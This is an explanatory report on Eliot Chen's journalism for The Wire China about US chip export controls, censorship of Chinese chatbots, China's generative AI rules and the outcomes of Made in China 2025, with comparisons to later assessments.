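# Eliot Chen's reporting on China's AI policy and the US–China technology rivalry

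## Who Eliot Chen is and what he has written about Chinese AI

Eliot Chen is a journalist who covered Chinese business and politics from Toronto for The Wire China, a weekly online magazine about China's economy. Some of his reporting is about Chinese and US policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government wants its companies to lead in AI and also wants to control the content that AI products give the public. The US government has tried since 2022 to keep China from getting the most powerful computer chips.

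Chen comes from Hong Kong and speaks Cantonese and Mandarin. He studied at Princeton, where his thesis on media manipulation and public opinion in China won four awards, including best thesis in the Department of Politics, according to his author page at The Wire China. While a student, he spent ten weeks at MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, doing research directly relevant to his later reporting.

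*“Made in China 2025” Unmade?* examined press coverage of Made in China 2025, the ten-year industrial plan that Beijing published in May 2015 for ten advanced manufacturing sectors. Chen collected 2,975 articles that mentioned the plan, 2,542 of them from Xinhua and People's Daily, the main official outlets, and the rest from five American publications. Official coverage almost stopped on 17 May 2018, more than a month before American newspapers began to report the change. Two months before it stopped, the US Trade Representative had named the plan 116 times in the report that made the case for tariffs. Yet "core technology", a phrase tied to the same policy, then became more common in the official press. Chen concluded that Beijing had made a "concession in perception" and kept the policy. He wrote that he would need more cases before drawing a general link between foreign pressure and Chinese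 coverage. His scoring of the American articles' tone was the weaker half of the study, because it rated words one at a time and so, as he admitted, missed negation and irony.

Chen also worked as a researcher in the Human Rights Initiative at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, announced his move to The Wire China and mentioned his translation work in The Guardian. The Wire China now describes him as a former staff writer on his author page and in the note under a September 2025 article. Neither gives the date he left.

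### The Wire China and WireScreen

David Barboza founded The Wire China, which launched in April 2020. He had been a Shanghai correspondent for The New York Times and won a Pulitzer Prize in 2013 for exposing corruption at high levels of the Chinese government. According to its *About Us* page, the magazine publishes 45 issues a year, each with a cover story of about 3,000 words. Most of the content is for subscribers, who pay $25 a month.

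The magazine has a sister business, WireScreen, and both belong to The Wire Digital Inc., a venture-backed New York company. According to WireScreen's *About Us* page, Barboza cofounded the business in 2019 with Lynn Zhang, who used to work in private equity. The *David Barboza* page of the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego also lists him as WireScreen's chief executive. WireScreen sells software that combines business registrations, shareholder disclosures, procurement notices, patents and court filings so that customers can see who owns and controls a Chinese firm. According to Nieman Reports' *David Barboza* page, he has been turning what his journalists gather into a product for companies.

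This connection is relevant to Chen's reporting on US trade restrictions. WireScreen's customers include federal agencies, defence contractors and companies that have to enforce those restrictions, so it presumably gains when there are more of them. Nothing in Chen's articles suggests that the connection influenced his reporting. The charts in his 2023 cover story on Nvidia, the American chip designer, credit S&P Capital IQ and company annual reports.

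### Some basic terms

Generative AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Ernie, from the Chinese search company Baidu, produce text, images or other content in response to a request. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the country's internet and online algorithms and is the lead agency for its generative AI rules. Industrial policy is state action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, tax relief, research money or procurement rules. Chen's recurring example is Made in China 2025.

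AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models. As Chen explained in *The AI Lockout* (2023), an ordinary computer's central processor mostly does calculations one by one, while a graphics processor splits a big job into thousands or millions of simple tasks and does them all at once. Nvidia first built such chips to work out the colour of every pixel on a screen, and the same design turned out to suit AI. Today's AI systems don't fit on a single chip, so engineers wire many together. The speed at which the chips pass data to one another (interconnect bandwidth) therefore matters as well as the speed at which each chip calculates.

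Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology to certain buyers abroad, or require a government licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The Biden administration issued its main controls on chips for China in October 2022. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the administration wanted to cut China off from high-end chips and from the design tools, machinery and components it might use to make its own. The administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

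Nvidia's experience shows how much the effect of such a rule depends on where its limits are set. In August 2022 the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop selling its most important chip, the A100, to Chinese customers. The October rules then set limits on calculating speed and interconnect speed together, "exactly where the A100 sits", as the researcher Lennart Heim told Chen. Nvidia kept the calculating speed, cut the interconnect speed by a third, and sold the result in China as the A800. Heim pointed out that the company could do the same with later and stronger chips, and Nvidia did so with the H800. In October 2023 Washington changed the rule and banned the sale of both chips to China.

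Chen mainly argued in that article that China had lost access to software as well as hardware. Since 2006 Nvidia had spent more than $10 billion on CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, and from 2011 it worked with China's Ministry of Education to offer CUDA courses in universities. Moving code written in CUDA to another platform takes a lot of work, so a rival chip is a poor substitute even if it is equally fast. Fubon Securities, a Taiwanese brokerage, estimated that 95 percent of China's large data centres ran on Nvidia chips.

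His sources disagreed about the effects of the controls. The semiconductor analyst Hans Mosesmann thought the AI boom had come two or three years too early for China. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who has tracked the world's fastest supercomputers for decades, expected the controls to slow Chinese work without stopping it. Chen's short-term view was closer to Dongarra's, because Chinese companies and local governments had stockpiled A100s and could partly compensate by spending more money and time. He saw trouble in the longer term, because older chips use more electricity for the same work and the best Chinese designs, from Huawei and the start-up Biren, depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had to obey the American rules. Analysts told him that building a Chinese factory to rival TSMC's could easily take a decade.

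### The articles

Four of Chen's articles on AI and technology policy are open to read in full:

- 12 March 2023: *The AI Lockout*, on Nvidia and the first American chip controls. The web version stops at the paywall after the opening, but a PDF on the magazine's site has the whole text.
- Late March 2023: an article in The Wire China on Chinese chatbots, and whether censorship would hold them back.
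- 13 April 2025: *Grading Day*, in The Wire China, on how far China had met the goals of Made in China 2025.
- 7 September 2025: The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), with Noah Berman, on how officials in Washington built the chip controls and how the second Trump administration changed course.

Two free newsletters from The Wire China, *Nvidia China and the AI Revolution* (2023) and *Factory of Dreams* (2025), confirm Chen's byline and the dates of *The AI Lockout* and *Grading Day*. Chen's chatbot article opens by saying that Baidu had released Ernie "last week", which dates it to the week after the 16 March unveiling reported in Taylor's *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (2023).

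Other articles are behind the paywall, with only a short summary outside it. Chen's author page gives no dates for them:

- Probably 2024: *Hacking the Hackers*, in The Wire China, on a Chinese hacking company at the centre of a data leak and its ties to a state-backed research group.
- Probably 2024: *Teacher's Pet*, in The Wire China, on how the AI company iFlytek prospered after Beijing's crackdown on private tutoring.
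- Undated: *The Moonlighter*, in The Wire China, on a former Google engineer's conviction for economic espionage.
- Undated, but not before 2025: *Inside Job*, in The Wire China, on the alleged smuggling of AI chips to China through a customer of the server maker Super Micro.

The 2024 date is a guess based on the order of the page, which lists the first two pieces on either side of a mining story written almost two years after the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. Chen also made shorter data features for The Wire China. *Little Giants, Big Expectations* looked at the companies in a Beijing initiative, and *Making Sense of Sanctions* sorted American trade restrictions by type and severity.

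It is unclear whether Chen wrote *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions*, which The Wire China published in December 2024. Its free opening paragraphs name no writer, and Semafor's *China is catching up to US tech rivals* (2024) credited only the magazine, so it is safer to do the same.

Several of Chen's colleagues at The Wire China wrote about the same subjects, so readers can easily mistake their work for his. Rachel Cheung wrote *The Race to Regulate* (October 2023) and a report on the safety of Chinese self-driving cars, which ran in the same issue as *Grading Day*. Savannah Billman wrote *Meet China's AI Enforcers*, which profiles the government bodies that manage China's AI rollout and was on the magazine's home page in October 2026.

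### How he reports

The magazine asks its writers to do at least 25 interviews, ideally, before writing a cover story. Most of the people Chen quotes are specialists who speak under their own names. *The AI Lockout* quotes ten, from a stock analyst to the managers of supercomputers at Princeton and in Texas. Because the experts are named, readers can check their predictions, such as Heim's about the throttled chips, and look up who employs them. But all ten worked at American or British institutions, and the article quotes nobody from a Chinese AI company. The chatbot piece, published later the same month, quotes four experts, two of whom (Heim and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding) also appear in *The AI Lockout*. These articles are good evidence of what well-informed outsiders thought in March 2023, but they offer little evidence of what Chinese engineers and censors were doing.

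Company and government documents are more reliable on the questions they cover. Nvidia disclosed that the order of August 2022 threatened $400 million of sales, and warned in its annual report that the new requirements might push Chinese customers towards other suppliers. Filings like these establish what a company earned and what it told investors it feared, but not whether the fear was justified. Six months after the order, Nvidia posted record sales. Other figures in the same article are less certain. The 95 percent for data centres is a broker's estimate, and the claim that Biren's chip could beat the A100 came from Biren. Chen makes this clear in both cases. He is occasionally imprecise about dates. *Grading Day* dates Beijing's going quiet about Made in China 2025 to "around April 2018", but his own count of articles at MacroPolo had put the break at 17 May.

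*Walling Off China* relies on anonymous sources, which The Wire China says it tries to avoid. The magazine spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, many of whom would talk only anonymously because they were describing internal deliberations or feared reprisals from the current administration. Such interviews are often the only way to learn what officials said to each other in private. Chen and Berman usually say how many people support a delicate claim, which helps readers judge it. They cite four people for an aggressive instruction from President Biden to his staff, but only one for the Commerce Department's failed proposal to let Nvidia keep selling a chip much like the A800. Readers can't weigh the motives of unnamed sources, and several of the named officials had helped design the policy that President Trump was loosening. The White House, the Commerce Department and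 BIS did not respond to requests for comment, so the administration's side comes mostly from public statements and one unnamed official.

For *The Moonlighter*, the magazine attended the San Francisco trial of Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer. This let its reporter hear testimony under oath and watch the other side challenge it, which an interview doesn't allow. Ding was convicted of trade secrets theft and economic espionage. The conviction concerns only him and the start-up he was trying to launch in China, so it doesn't show how common such theft is or whether what he took improved any Chinese AI system. The smuggling in *Inside Job* is still an accusation, which the article's summary describes with the word "allegedly."

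## 2023: Chinese chatbots, censorship and the first rules for generative AI

When The Wire China published Chen's article on Chinese chatbots in March 2023, China had no rules written specifically for generative AI. Baidu's unveiling of its chatbot, Ernie, had gone badly the week before. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, showed a recorded video instead of a live demonstration, and the company's share price fell 10 percent before recovering. Taylor put the loss at $3 billion. Ernie still wasn't fully open to the public, and Chen suggested that Beijing's unease about the technology might be part of the reason. He asked whether censorship would keep Chinese companies from seriously challenging the leading Western ones.

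### Chen's argument

Beijing had just blocked ChatGPT's website, and Nikkei Asia, which Chen cited, reported that regulators had told Chinese technology companies not to offer access to the service. But AI was also a national priority. Chen saw cautious openness in remarks by Wang Zhigang, the science minister, who called ChatGPT "really hot" and said that China should balance AI development with stronger "ethical norms".

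A powerful chatbot is hard to control tightly because it writes new text for every question, and its makers can't predict all of it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told Chen that he expected "a fundamental trade off between usefulness and control over content". Chen doesn't explain in the article how the trade-off would work, but presumably a company that must avoid even one embarrassing answer has to make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions too.

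Chen then explained the two points at which a company can censor a model. First, it can keep unwanted material out of the training data, so that the model never learns about it. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did this with nudity, and as a result, Lennart Heim told Chen, the model "basically has no concept of nudity." But Stable Diffusion is open source, so other people trained it on nude pictures and released a version called Unstable Diffusion.

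A company can also let the model learn about a subject and then block requests or answers that touch on it. Social media platforms had blocked content for years with keyword blacklists and algorithms. Users find ways round such blocks. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an image generator that refuses to draw a bloody horse but will draw a horse in a pool of red liquid, which looks much the same.

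Western companies censor their models too. Jeffrey Ding pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to discuss political or religious topics. But OpenAI wrote its own content policy and could change it, while a Chinese company has to work out what the state will tolerate. In early tests that Chen cited, the Wall Street Journal found that four Chinese chatbots refused to engage with questions about Xi Jinping or Chinese politics, and MIT Technology Review found that a Baidu image generator wouldn't return pictures of Tiananmen Square.

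Chen thought that Chinese companies had an advantage in this work, because they had censored search results and social media for years. China Digital Times, a website that monitors Chinese internet controls, had published a leaked list of more than 35,000 banned search terms related to Xi alone, including words that sound like his name. The companies also knew how to manage large numbers of human censors. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* cites a Chinese outlet's 2019 report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had more than 3,000 censors in one city. It also reports that companies posted over 1.7 million censorship-related job advertisements between 2015 and 2022.

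The word lists are probably less of an advantage than the people. A list can catch a forbidden name, but a chatbot can express a forbidden idea without using any listed word, which is the problem Engler illustrated with the horse.

Chen's last argument was that the biggest obstacle of all might be the changed relationship between China's technology companies and its government. Companies such as Baidu and Alibaba used to move fast and experiment with lightly regulated technologies. After Beijing's crackdown on the industry in 2021, they knew the danger of getting ahead of the regulators. Western governments had tolerated the occasional bad answer from ChatGPT, but Chen doubted that China's would be as understanding, and he expected Baidu to be cautious.

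### How human feedback shapes a model

The article is imprecise about one technical step when it says that people review a model's output to fine-tune its performance "in real time". The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally takes place before a company releases the model. The model produces several answers to the same question, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a person would like an answer. The chatbot then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the chatbot tends to produce strange answers that happen to score well. A company can repeat the process for later versions, but the raters don't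 correct the chatbot while the public is using it.

Chen also wrote that human corrections make a model's answers accurate and truthful. They may help, but the method rewards whatever answers the raters prefer or are told to prefer. If raters are told to prefer Beijing's position on Taiwan, the chatbot will learn to give it.

Human feedback therefore gives a company a third place to censor, between the training data and the filter on the output. Ding's remark about ChatGPT described a habit of this kind, which OpenAI had trained into the model. People who download a model and run it on their own computers avoid the company's filter, but they have to retrain the model to remove its trained habits.

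### From the draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC published draft rules in April 2023, less than a month after Ernie's debut. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) put them into English in *Translation*. The hardest requirement was that both the training data and the chatbot's answers be "true and accurate". Sheehan (2023), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, called this "a potentially insurmountable hurdle". A language model produces likely text, some of which is false however carefully the developer chooses the data.

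The final Interim Measures came out on 10 July. The CAC issued them with six other central regulators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They were noticeably softer than the draft. *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, explains that the regulators responded to criticism by deleting the demand for true and accurate output. Companies must now take "effective measures" to make answers more accurate and reliable, which is a requirement they can meet. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) lists three other requirements that the regulators dropped: a ban on profiling users, checks on users' real names, and a three-month deadline for retraining a model to stop it from producing the same illegal content again.

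The change on real names may have mattered less than it seems. China already had rules on "deep synthesis", meaning artificially generated content, which took effect in January 2023. These rules have their own identity checks and cover most generative AI. Chatbot makers were therefore already subject to regulation when Chen wrote, although Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the July text as the country's first binding regulation on generative AI.

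The political demands stayed in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). In AGORA's English text, Article 4 requires companies to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 9 makes a company responsible, as the producer, for what its chatbot writes. A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking it, as Beijing had done with ChatGPT.

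But Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This is a big exemption because it lets laboratories build and test models without first satisfying the censors. The trade-off that Sheehan described therefore affects products more than research. Other articles encourage work on chips and algorithms and promote shared training data and computing resources, in line with Beijing's wider financial support for AI firms.

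The Wire China interviewed Sheehan a few weeks after the July rules appeared. The interview was prompted by his Carnegie paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the first of three on how the government writes such rules. The introduction doesn't include the interviewer's name, so there is no good reason to credit the interview to Chen, even though he had quoted Sheehan in March.

### The algorithm registry

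Chen doesn't seem to have written about the algorithm registry, though it is the CAC's main way of enforcing the rules he was expecting. Regulators set it up in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a user's feed. A company whose service could influence public opinion had ten working days after launch to file its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment of the algorithm. The public sees only part of the filing. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) examined the registry's user manual and found that companies upload their security self-assessments as files that outsiders can't read.

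The Interim Measures refer back to this system, and on paper little changed. In practice the CAC built a second and much stricter procedure for chatbots and other generative AI open to the public. The best account is by a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who read the official documents and interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers had guided companies through the process, which typically goes like this:

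1. The company makes the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. For a public generative AI product it then submits a longer file. This contains a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, so that officials or their contractors can question the model before release.
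4. If the answers don't satisfy the CAC, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again.

The CAC hasn't published what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that politically acceptable content comes first. *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a Wired article, mentions 31 categories of risk that developers must address, including discrimination, psychological harm and violations of socialist values. It also says that local offices forward the filings to the central CAC for final approval. The lawyers were less sure about this division of work, and some thought that provincial offices ran their own tests.

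Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies only need to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots, because the CAC can test a model before release and keep it offline.

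The number of companies that get stuck is unknown. By August 2024 the CAC had approved 190 models, but it doesn't publish failures, and one lawyer said a company can't really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again. The news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45 percent were registered. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to release them, so the unregistered share is a poor measure of how strict the CAC is. The agency was struggling with the number of filings, according to one lawyer, and its head promised that August to lower the cost for companies.

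### What became of the trade-off

Ernie opened to everyone on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. DW's *China* (2023) reported that Baichuan and Zhipu AI released their chatbots at the same time. Ernie had been invitation-only for five months, and Irene Zhang (2023), in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure*, thought that the release probably followed official approval. Chen had been right to expect a slow start, though it is unclear whether Baidu was being careful or just waiting for permission.

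The censorship was as heavy as he expected. When AFP tested Ernie at its launch, the chatbot gave state-approved answers to some forbidden questions and wouldn't process others (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). More recently, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. In RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, its head of investigations, Arnaud Froger, says the models are "fed by propaganda" and designed so that people can't use them to get round censorship. RSF campaigns against Chinese censorship and uses strong language, but its findings agree with AFP's.

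None of this stopped people from using Chinese chatbots, even where they had a free choice. DeepSeek had about 97 million monthly users in April 2025, and 69 percent of them (about 67 million) were outside China, according to figures in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025), a study that put identical questions to Chinese and Western chatbots. Chinese models also came close to American ones in ability. The fear Chen reported, that censorship might keep China's companies from mounting a real challenge, looks mistaken.

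Sheehan's trade-off exists, but it seems narrower than the word "fundamental" suggests. Censorship worsens DeepSeek's answers about the history of Tiananmen Square, but someone who wants help with a computer program hardly notices it. Popularity is only a rough guide to quality, though, and nobody can compare today's Chinese models with the ones the same companies would have built without the rules. Each extra round of testing takes time, which may have kept some products from ever appearing.

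Chen also treated AI mainly as a problem for the censors, but it has since become one of their best tools. In the early years of the Chinese internet, human reviewers did most of the censoring. A Carnegie Endowment study (2026) describes the shift to automated moderation as the number of users passed one billion, and gives the example of a message that never reached the sender's colleague because of a phrase in it. If software can do this, the large workforces that Chen counted as an advantage matter less than they did in 2023.

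### The rules in 2026

The Interim Measures are still in force, together with the older rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. In March 2026 regulators added ethics reviews for some risky AI work. On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies published rules for AI services, such as virtual companions, that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July.

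According to Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the new rules repeat the usual political prohibitions, but much of the text is about harm to users. Companies may not encourage emotional dependence or offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems to be in danger of suicide. They must also send the provincial CAC a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Work assistants, educational services and ordinary question-and-answer chatbots are exempt unless they involve a continuing emotional relationship. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), in the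 official Economic Information Daily, lists customer service among the fields concerned, although the rules exempt it on the same condition.

Several large companies withdrew products before the deadline. Wency Chen reported in the South China Morning Post (*Are we human?*, 2026) that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were disabling the custom characters that users had built. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. Qwen's users were to lose their old conversations, and people protested about losing their chat histories (Stanciuc, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, 2026).

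The fines can hardly explain this, since they are small for companies of this size. They normally run from about $1,500 to $15,000, and reach $30,000 if someone comes to harm. Regulators can also suspend a service, and the companies may have decided that custom characters weren't worth the trouble of the new checks. That would fit Eliot Chen's view in 2023 that fear of the regulator shapes what Chinese companies release. ByteDance told users only that it was adjusting the product's functions.

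## 2024 to spring 2025: state support for technology and the results of Made in China 2025

Beijing limits what Chinese chatbots may write, but it also pays for much of the technology behind them. Chen's main article on that support is *Grading Day*, which The Wire China published in April 2025, the deadline year for Made in China 2025. The plan's ten sectors didn't include AI, but they did include computer chips, which Chinese AI companies depend on.

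### How the plan worked

The plan that Premier Li Keqiang approved set broad official goals for China to join the world's manufacturing powers by 2025 and lead them by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Chen explained that officials avoided announcing production targets because they might have put China in breach of its World Trade Organization commitments. Instead, a committee of leading scientists set targets in the "green book" for market share and local content five and ten years ahead.

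The green book had more than 250 targets, according to *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Beijing called the book non-binding, but a vice-premier endorsed it, and most observers treat it as semi-official. Companies and local officials therefore knew what Beijing wanted, while Beijing could still tell trading partners it had set no quotas.

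The government pursued these targets with subsidies, tax exemptions, import tariffs and research money. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce, traces how this support grew. Cash grants to listed companies rose by 80 percent between 2015 and 2023, more slowly than the economy, and companies outside the plan's sectors gained at least as much as those inside. Tax breaks for innovation grew much faster, by 28.8 percent a year from 2018 to 2022. The state also bought stakes in companies through "guidance funds". By 2017 there were nearly 800, worth a total of 2.2 trillion yuan.

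Local governments took up the plan eagerly. In 2024, Craig Allen, then president of the US-China Business Council, met the governor of Anhui, a largely rural province, and heard him list the plan's industries as his own priorities. Chen used the story to show how far the plan reached. It also helps explain the waste that Boullenois and colleagues describe, as many local governments paid for the same kinds of projects.

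### Why Beijing stopped naming it

The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained in 2017 that Made in China 2025 was largely about replacing imports. In April 2018 the Trump administration announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, and trade talks in early May ended without a deal. Two weeks later, the official press went quiet about the plan. In his student research, Chen noticed that President Trump had promised relief that same week to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had lost its American suppliers for violating sanctions on Iran. He thought the two events might be connected but couldn't show it. There is better evidence that someone ordered the silence. That June, China Digital Times published a leaked directive reminding the media not to report on the plan.

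American negotiators wanted Beijing to stop subsidising the industries in Made in China 2025, and silence about the plan doesn't seem to have been one of their main demands. Beijing kept subsidising them under labels such as "high-quality growth". Jost Wübbeke, who wrote one of the first Western reports on Made in China 2025, told Chen that the 2021 five-year plan kept almost the same list of industries. But he thought the old name had helped to rally the country, and that newer slogans such as "new productive forces" were weaker.

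### The grades

In the article, Chen judged the plan a success in six sectors and a failure in two, and left two undecided. Seven months later, Blaugher and colleagues compared the same sectors with the green book's targets and judged the results more strictly.

| Sector | Grade in *Grading Day* | Result against the targets, according to the commission's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology, including chips | Failure | Missed its chip targets |
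| Machine tools and robots | Success | Missed in machine tools, mixed in robots |
| Aerospace | Failure | Missed in aviation, met most in space |
| Ships and marine engineering | Success | Met most |
| Rail equipment | Success | Missed its export goals |
| Energy-saving and electric cars | Success | Met most |
| Power equipment | Success | Met most |
| Farm machinery | Undecided | Missed most |
| New materials | Undecided | Unclear |
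| Medicines and medical devices | Success | Met most |

Chen doesn't state his criteria for the grades, and his evidence is mostly about how much China makes, sells or installs. The commission's staff used three measures: global market share, the share of products and parts that China supplies for itself, and whether Chinese companies had mastered particular technologies.

The difference matters most for robots. In 2023 Chinese factories had 1.8 million of them, more than 40 percent of the world's total, which is a success if the aim was to automate factories. But the green book's target was for Chinese makers to have 70 percent of the home market by 2025, and in 2024 they had about 52 percent. In machine tools, which belong to the same sector, Chinese companies had about a third of the home market against a target of 80 percent. Chen's article hardly discusses machine tools, so his grade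 is based mainly on robots.

One of his robot figures is also doubtful. He wrote that the number of robots per 10,000 people in China grew by 2,400 percent between 2015 and 2023. According to the commission's staff, yearly installations only tripled between 2015 and 2024, so the total could hardly have grown 25-fold.

Everyone agrees that China succeeded in electric cars. It made fewer than 100,000 in 2015 and 6.3 million in 2024, when it had 57 percent of the world market. But the planners hadn't foreseen this, and many of their targets were for the fuel consumption of ordinary engines, so the plan wasn't necessarily the reason. In shipbuilding, too, China gained for reasons other than the plan. Its yearly output rose by only 15 percent between 2015 and 2024, and its market share grew largely because other countries had cut back their yards. Blaugher and colleagues think China was already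 on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015.

Made in China 2025 clearly failed in aviation, though perhaps by a little less than readers would conclude from Chen's main figure. He reported that COMAC, the state-owned aircraft maker, had delivered only 14 of its C919 jets in the eight years since the first flight, while Boeing and Airbus had delivered almost 1,400 comparable planes to Chinese airlines in a decade. The commission's staff counted 13 C919 deliveries in 2024 alone, which met 7 percent of Chinese demand against a target of 10 percent, and the jet's engines still came from abroad.

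Chen reported that China had spent $142 billion on chips since 2014 and still struggled to make the most advanced ones, which he defined as 10 nanometres and below. The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space. China did much better with older chips, used in cars and household electronics. Its share of world capacity for these rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023.

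A single failing grade for the whole sector hides this. The grade also covers telecoms equipment, in which Boullenois and colleagues found China globally competitive, and it came early, because the green book set most of its chip goals for 2030. But China had already fallen far short of the interim goals. It was supposed to meet half of its own chip demand by 2020 and met 16.6 percent.

The Rhodium study examined whether China had become less dependent on imports and foreign companies, and whether its own companies had become competitive and technologically advanced, but it didn't grade sectors. Imports had become less of a weakness, partly because foreign companies had moved production to China under pressure. China still depended heavily on foreign companies for aircraft, advanced chips, machine tools and some medicines, although Chen and the commission's staff counted medicine as a success.

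The Rhodium study also describes economic drawbacks that the grades leave out. Productivity growth stagnated over the decade, and factories produced more than Chinese households could buy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a chapter of its annual report, is more favorable, and credits planning and "massive state funding" with overcoming earlier failures of industrial policy. Both may be right, since a country can build a strong industry and still spend too much on it.

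### Was self-sufficiency the aim?

Chen makes two statements about the purpose of Made in China 2025 that are hard to reconcile. He writes that self-sufficiency was "not, in fact, a primary goal" of the original plan, and that worsening relations with the West forced Beijing to put more emphasis on it. But he also writes that Li Keqiang made domestic substitution a central objective from the start. Li told foreign executives in June 2015 that the core of Made in China should be "Chinese equipment".

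Both can be true if substitution just means that Chinese companies take sales from foreign ones, since they can do this and still buy foreign parts. Each C919 that a Chinese airline buys may replace a Boeing, but COMAC can't build one without imported engines. Self-sufficiency is more demanding, because it means China could manage if foreign suppliers stopped selling to it. A government might want substitution for the profits and prestige without expecting ever to be cut off.

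Scott Kennedy of CSIS gave Chen some support for this reading. He said that the 2021 five-year plan discusses industrial policy "in the context of China facing restrictions on global technology", which Made in China 2025 had not done. He called this a subtle shift and thought American restrictions were partly responsible. His claim is more modest than Chen's, because he was describing how Beijing framed its policy and didn't say that self-sufficiency was a new goal.

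The original plan makes Chen's denial difficult to defend. It called for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and basic materials by 2025, and Boullenois and colleagues say that replacing imports and foreign companies' products was central to it. They trace the ambition to the 2000s. The motive probably changed later. In a speech published in 2020, Xi Jinping said he wanted a domestic supply system that could keep the economy going in extreme circumstances, which sounds like preparation for a blockade or a war. American restrictions seem to have made Beijing more anxious about an aim it already had, so it probably wouldn't give up that aim if the restrictions were lifted.

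### How support reaches companies

The plan's documents contain little detail about what individual companies get. Chen (2022), in *Little Giants, Big Expectations*, looked at one scheme, under which Beijing had given an official title to about 4,700 small and medium-sized companies in strategic industries. It chose them for their finances, patents and strategic relevance, and required them to have a minimum share of their staff in research. It promised 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) for 10,000 companies by 2025. That is only about $150,000 each, so Chen was probably right that the official endorsement, which attracts other investors, might matter as much as the money.

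Washington would also find it harder to sanction many obscure suppliers than a single company like Huawei. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist, told Chen that he had "low expectations of the government's ability to pick winning companies". Angela Zhang, the legal scholar, saw the large number of companies as a strength, because they would have to compete and Beijing could avoid betting heavily on a few. Subsidizing thousands of companies can still be wasteful, but each mistake is small.

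A company can also benefit from a rule aimed at others. According to The Wire China's summary of *Teacher's Pet*, iFlytek seems to have benefited when the tutoring crackdown brought down companies such as New Oriental.

The state also supports companies by showing political approval. Chen and Rachel Cheung's *A Seat at Xi's Table*, also in The Wire China, looked at the private companies that Xi invited to a meeting on 17 February 2025. He had held only one such meeting before, in 2018, during the first trade war. Fortune (2025) listed the founders of Huawei and the robot maker Unitree among the six executives who spoke, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was in the audience. Analysts called the meeting a symbolic end to the crackdown on technology companies. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, saw it as a way to encourage private investment and to show that private companies were leading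 in fields such as chips, AI and robotics. The invitations required no state spending, but they must have reassured investors after the crackdown of 2021.

### What Beijing funds in AI

Much of the current effort goes into computing power. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), written for the consultancy Sinolytics, describes a government-led expansion across China's regions. The country's AI computing capacity was 788 exaflops by June 2025 (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The market researcher IDC expected it to reach 2,782 exaflops by 2028.

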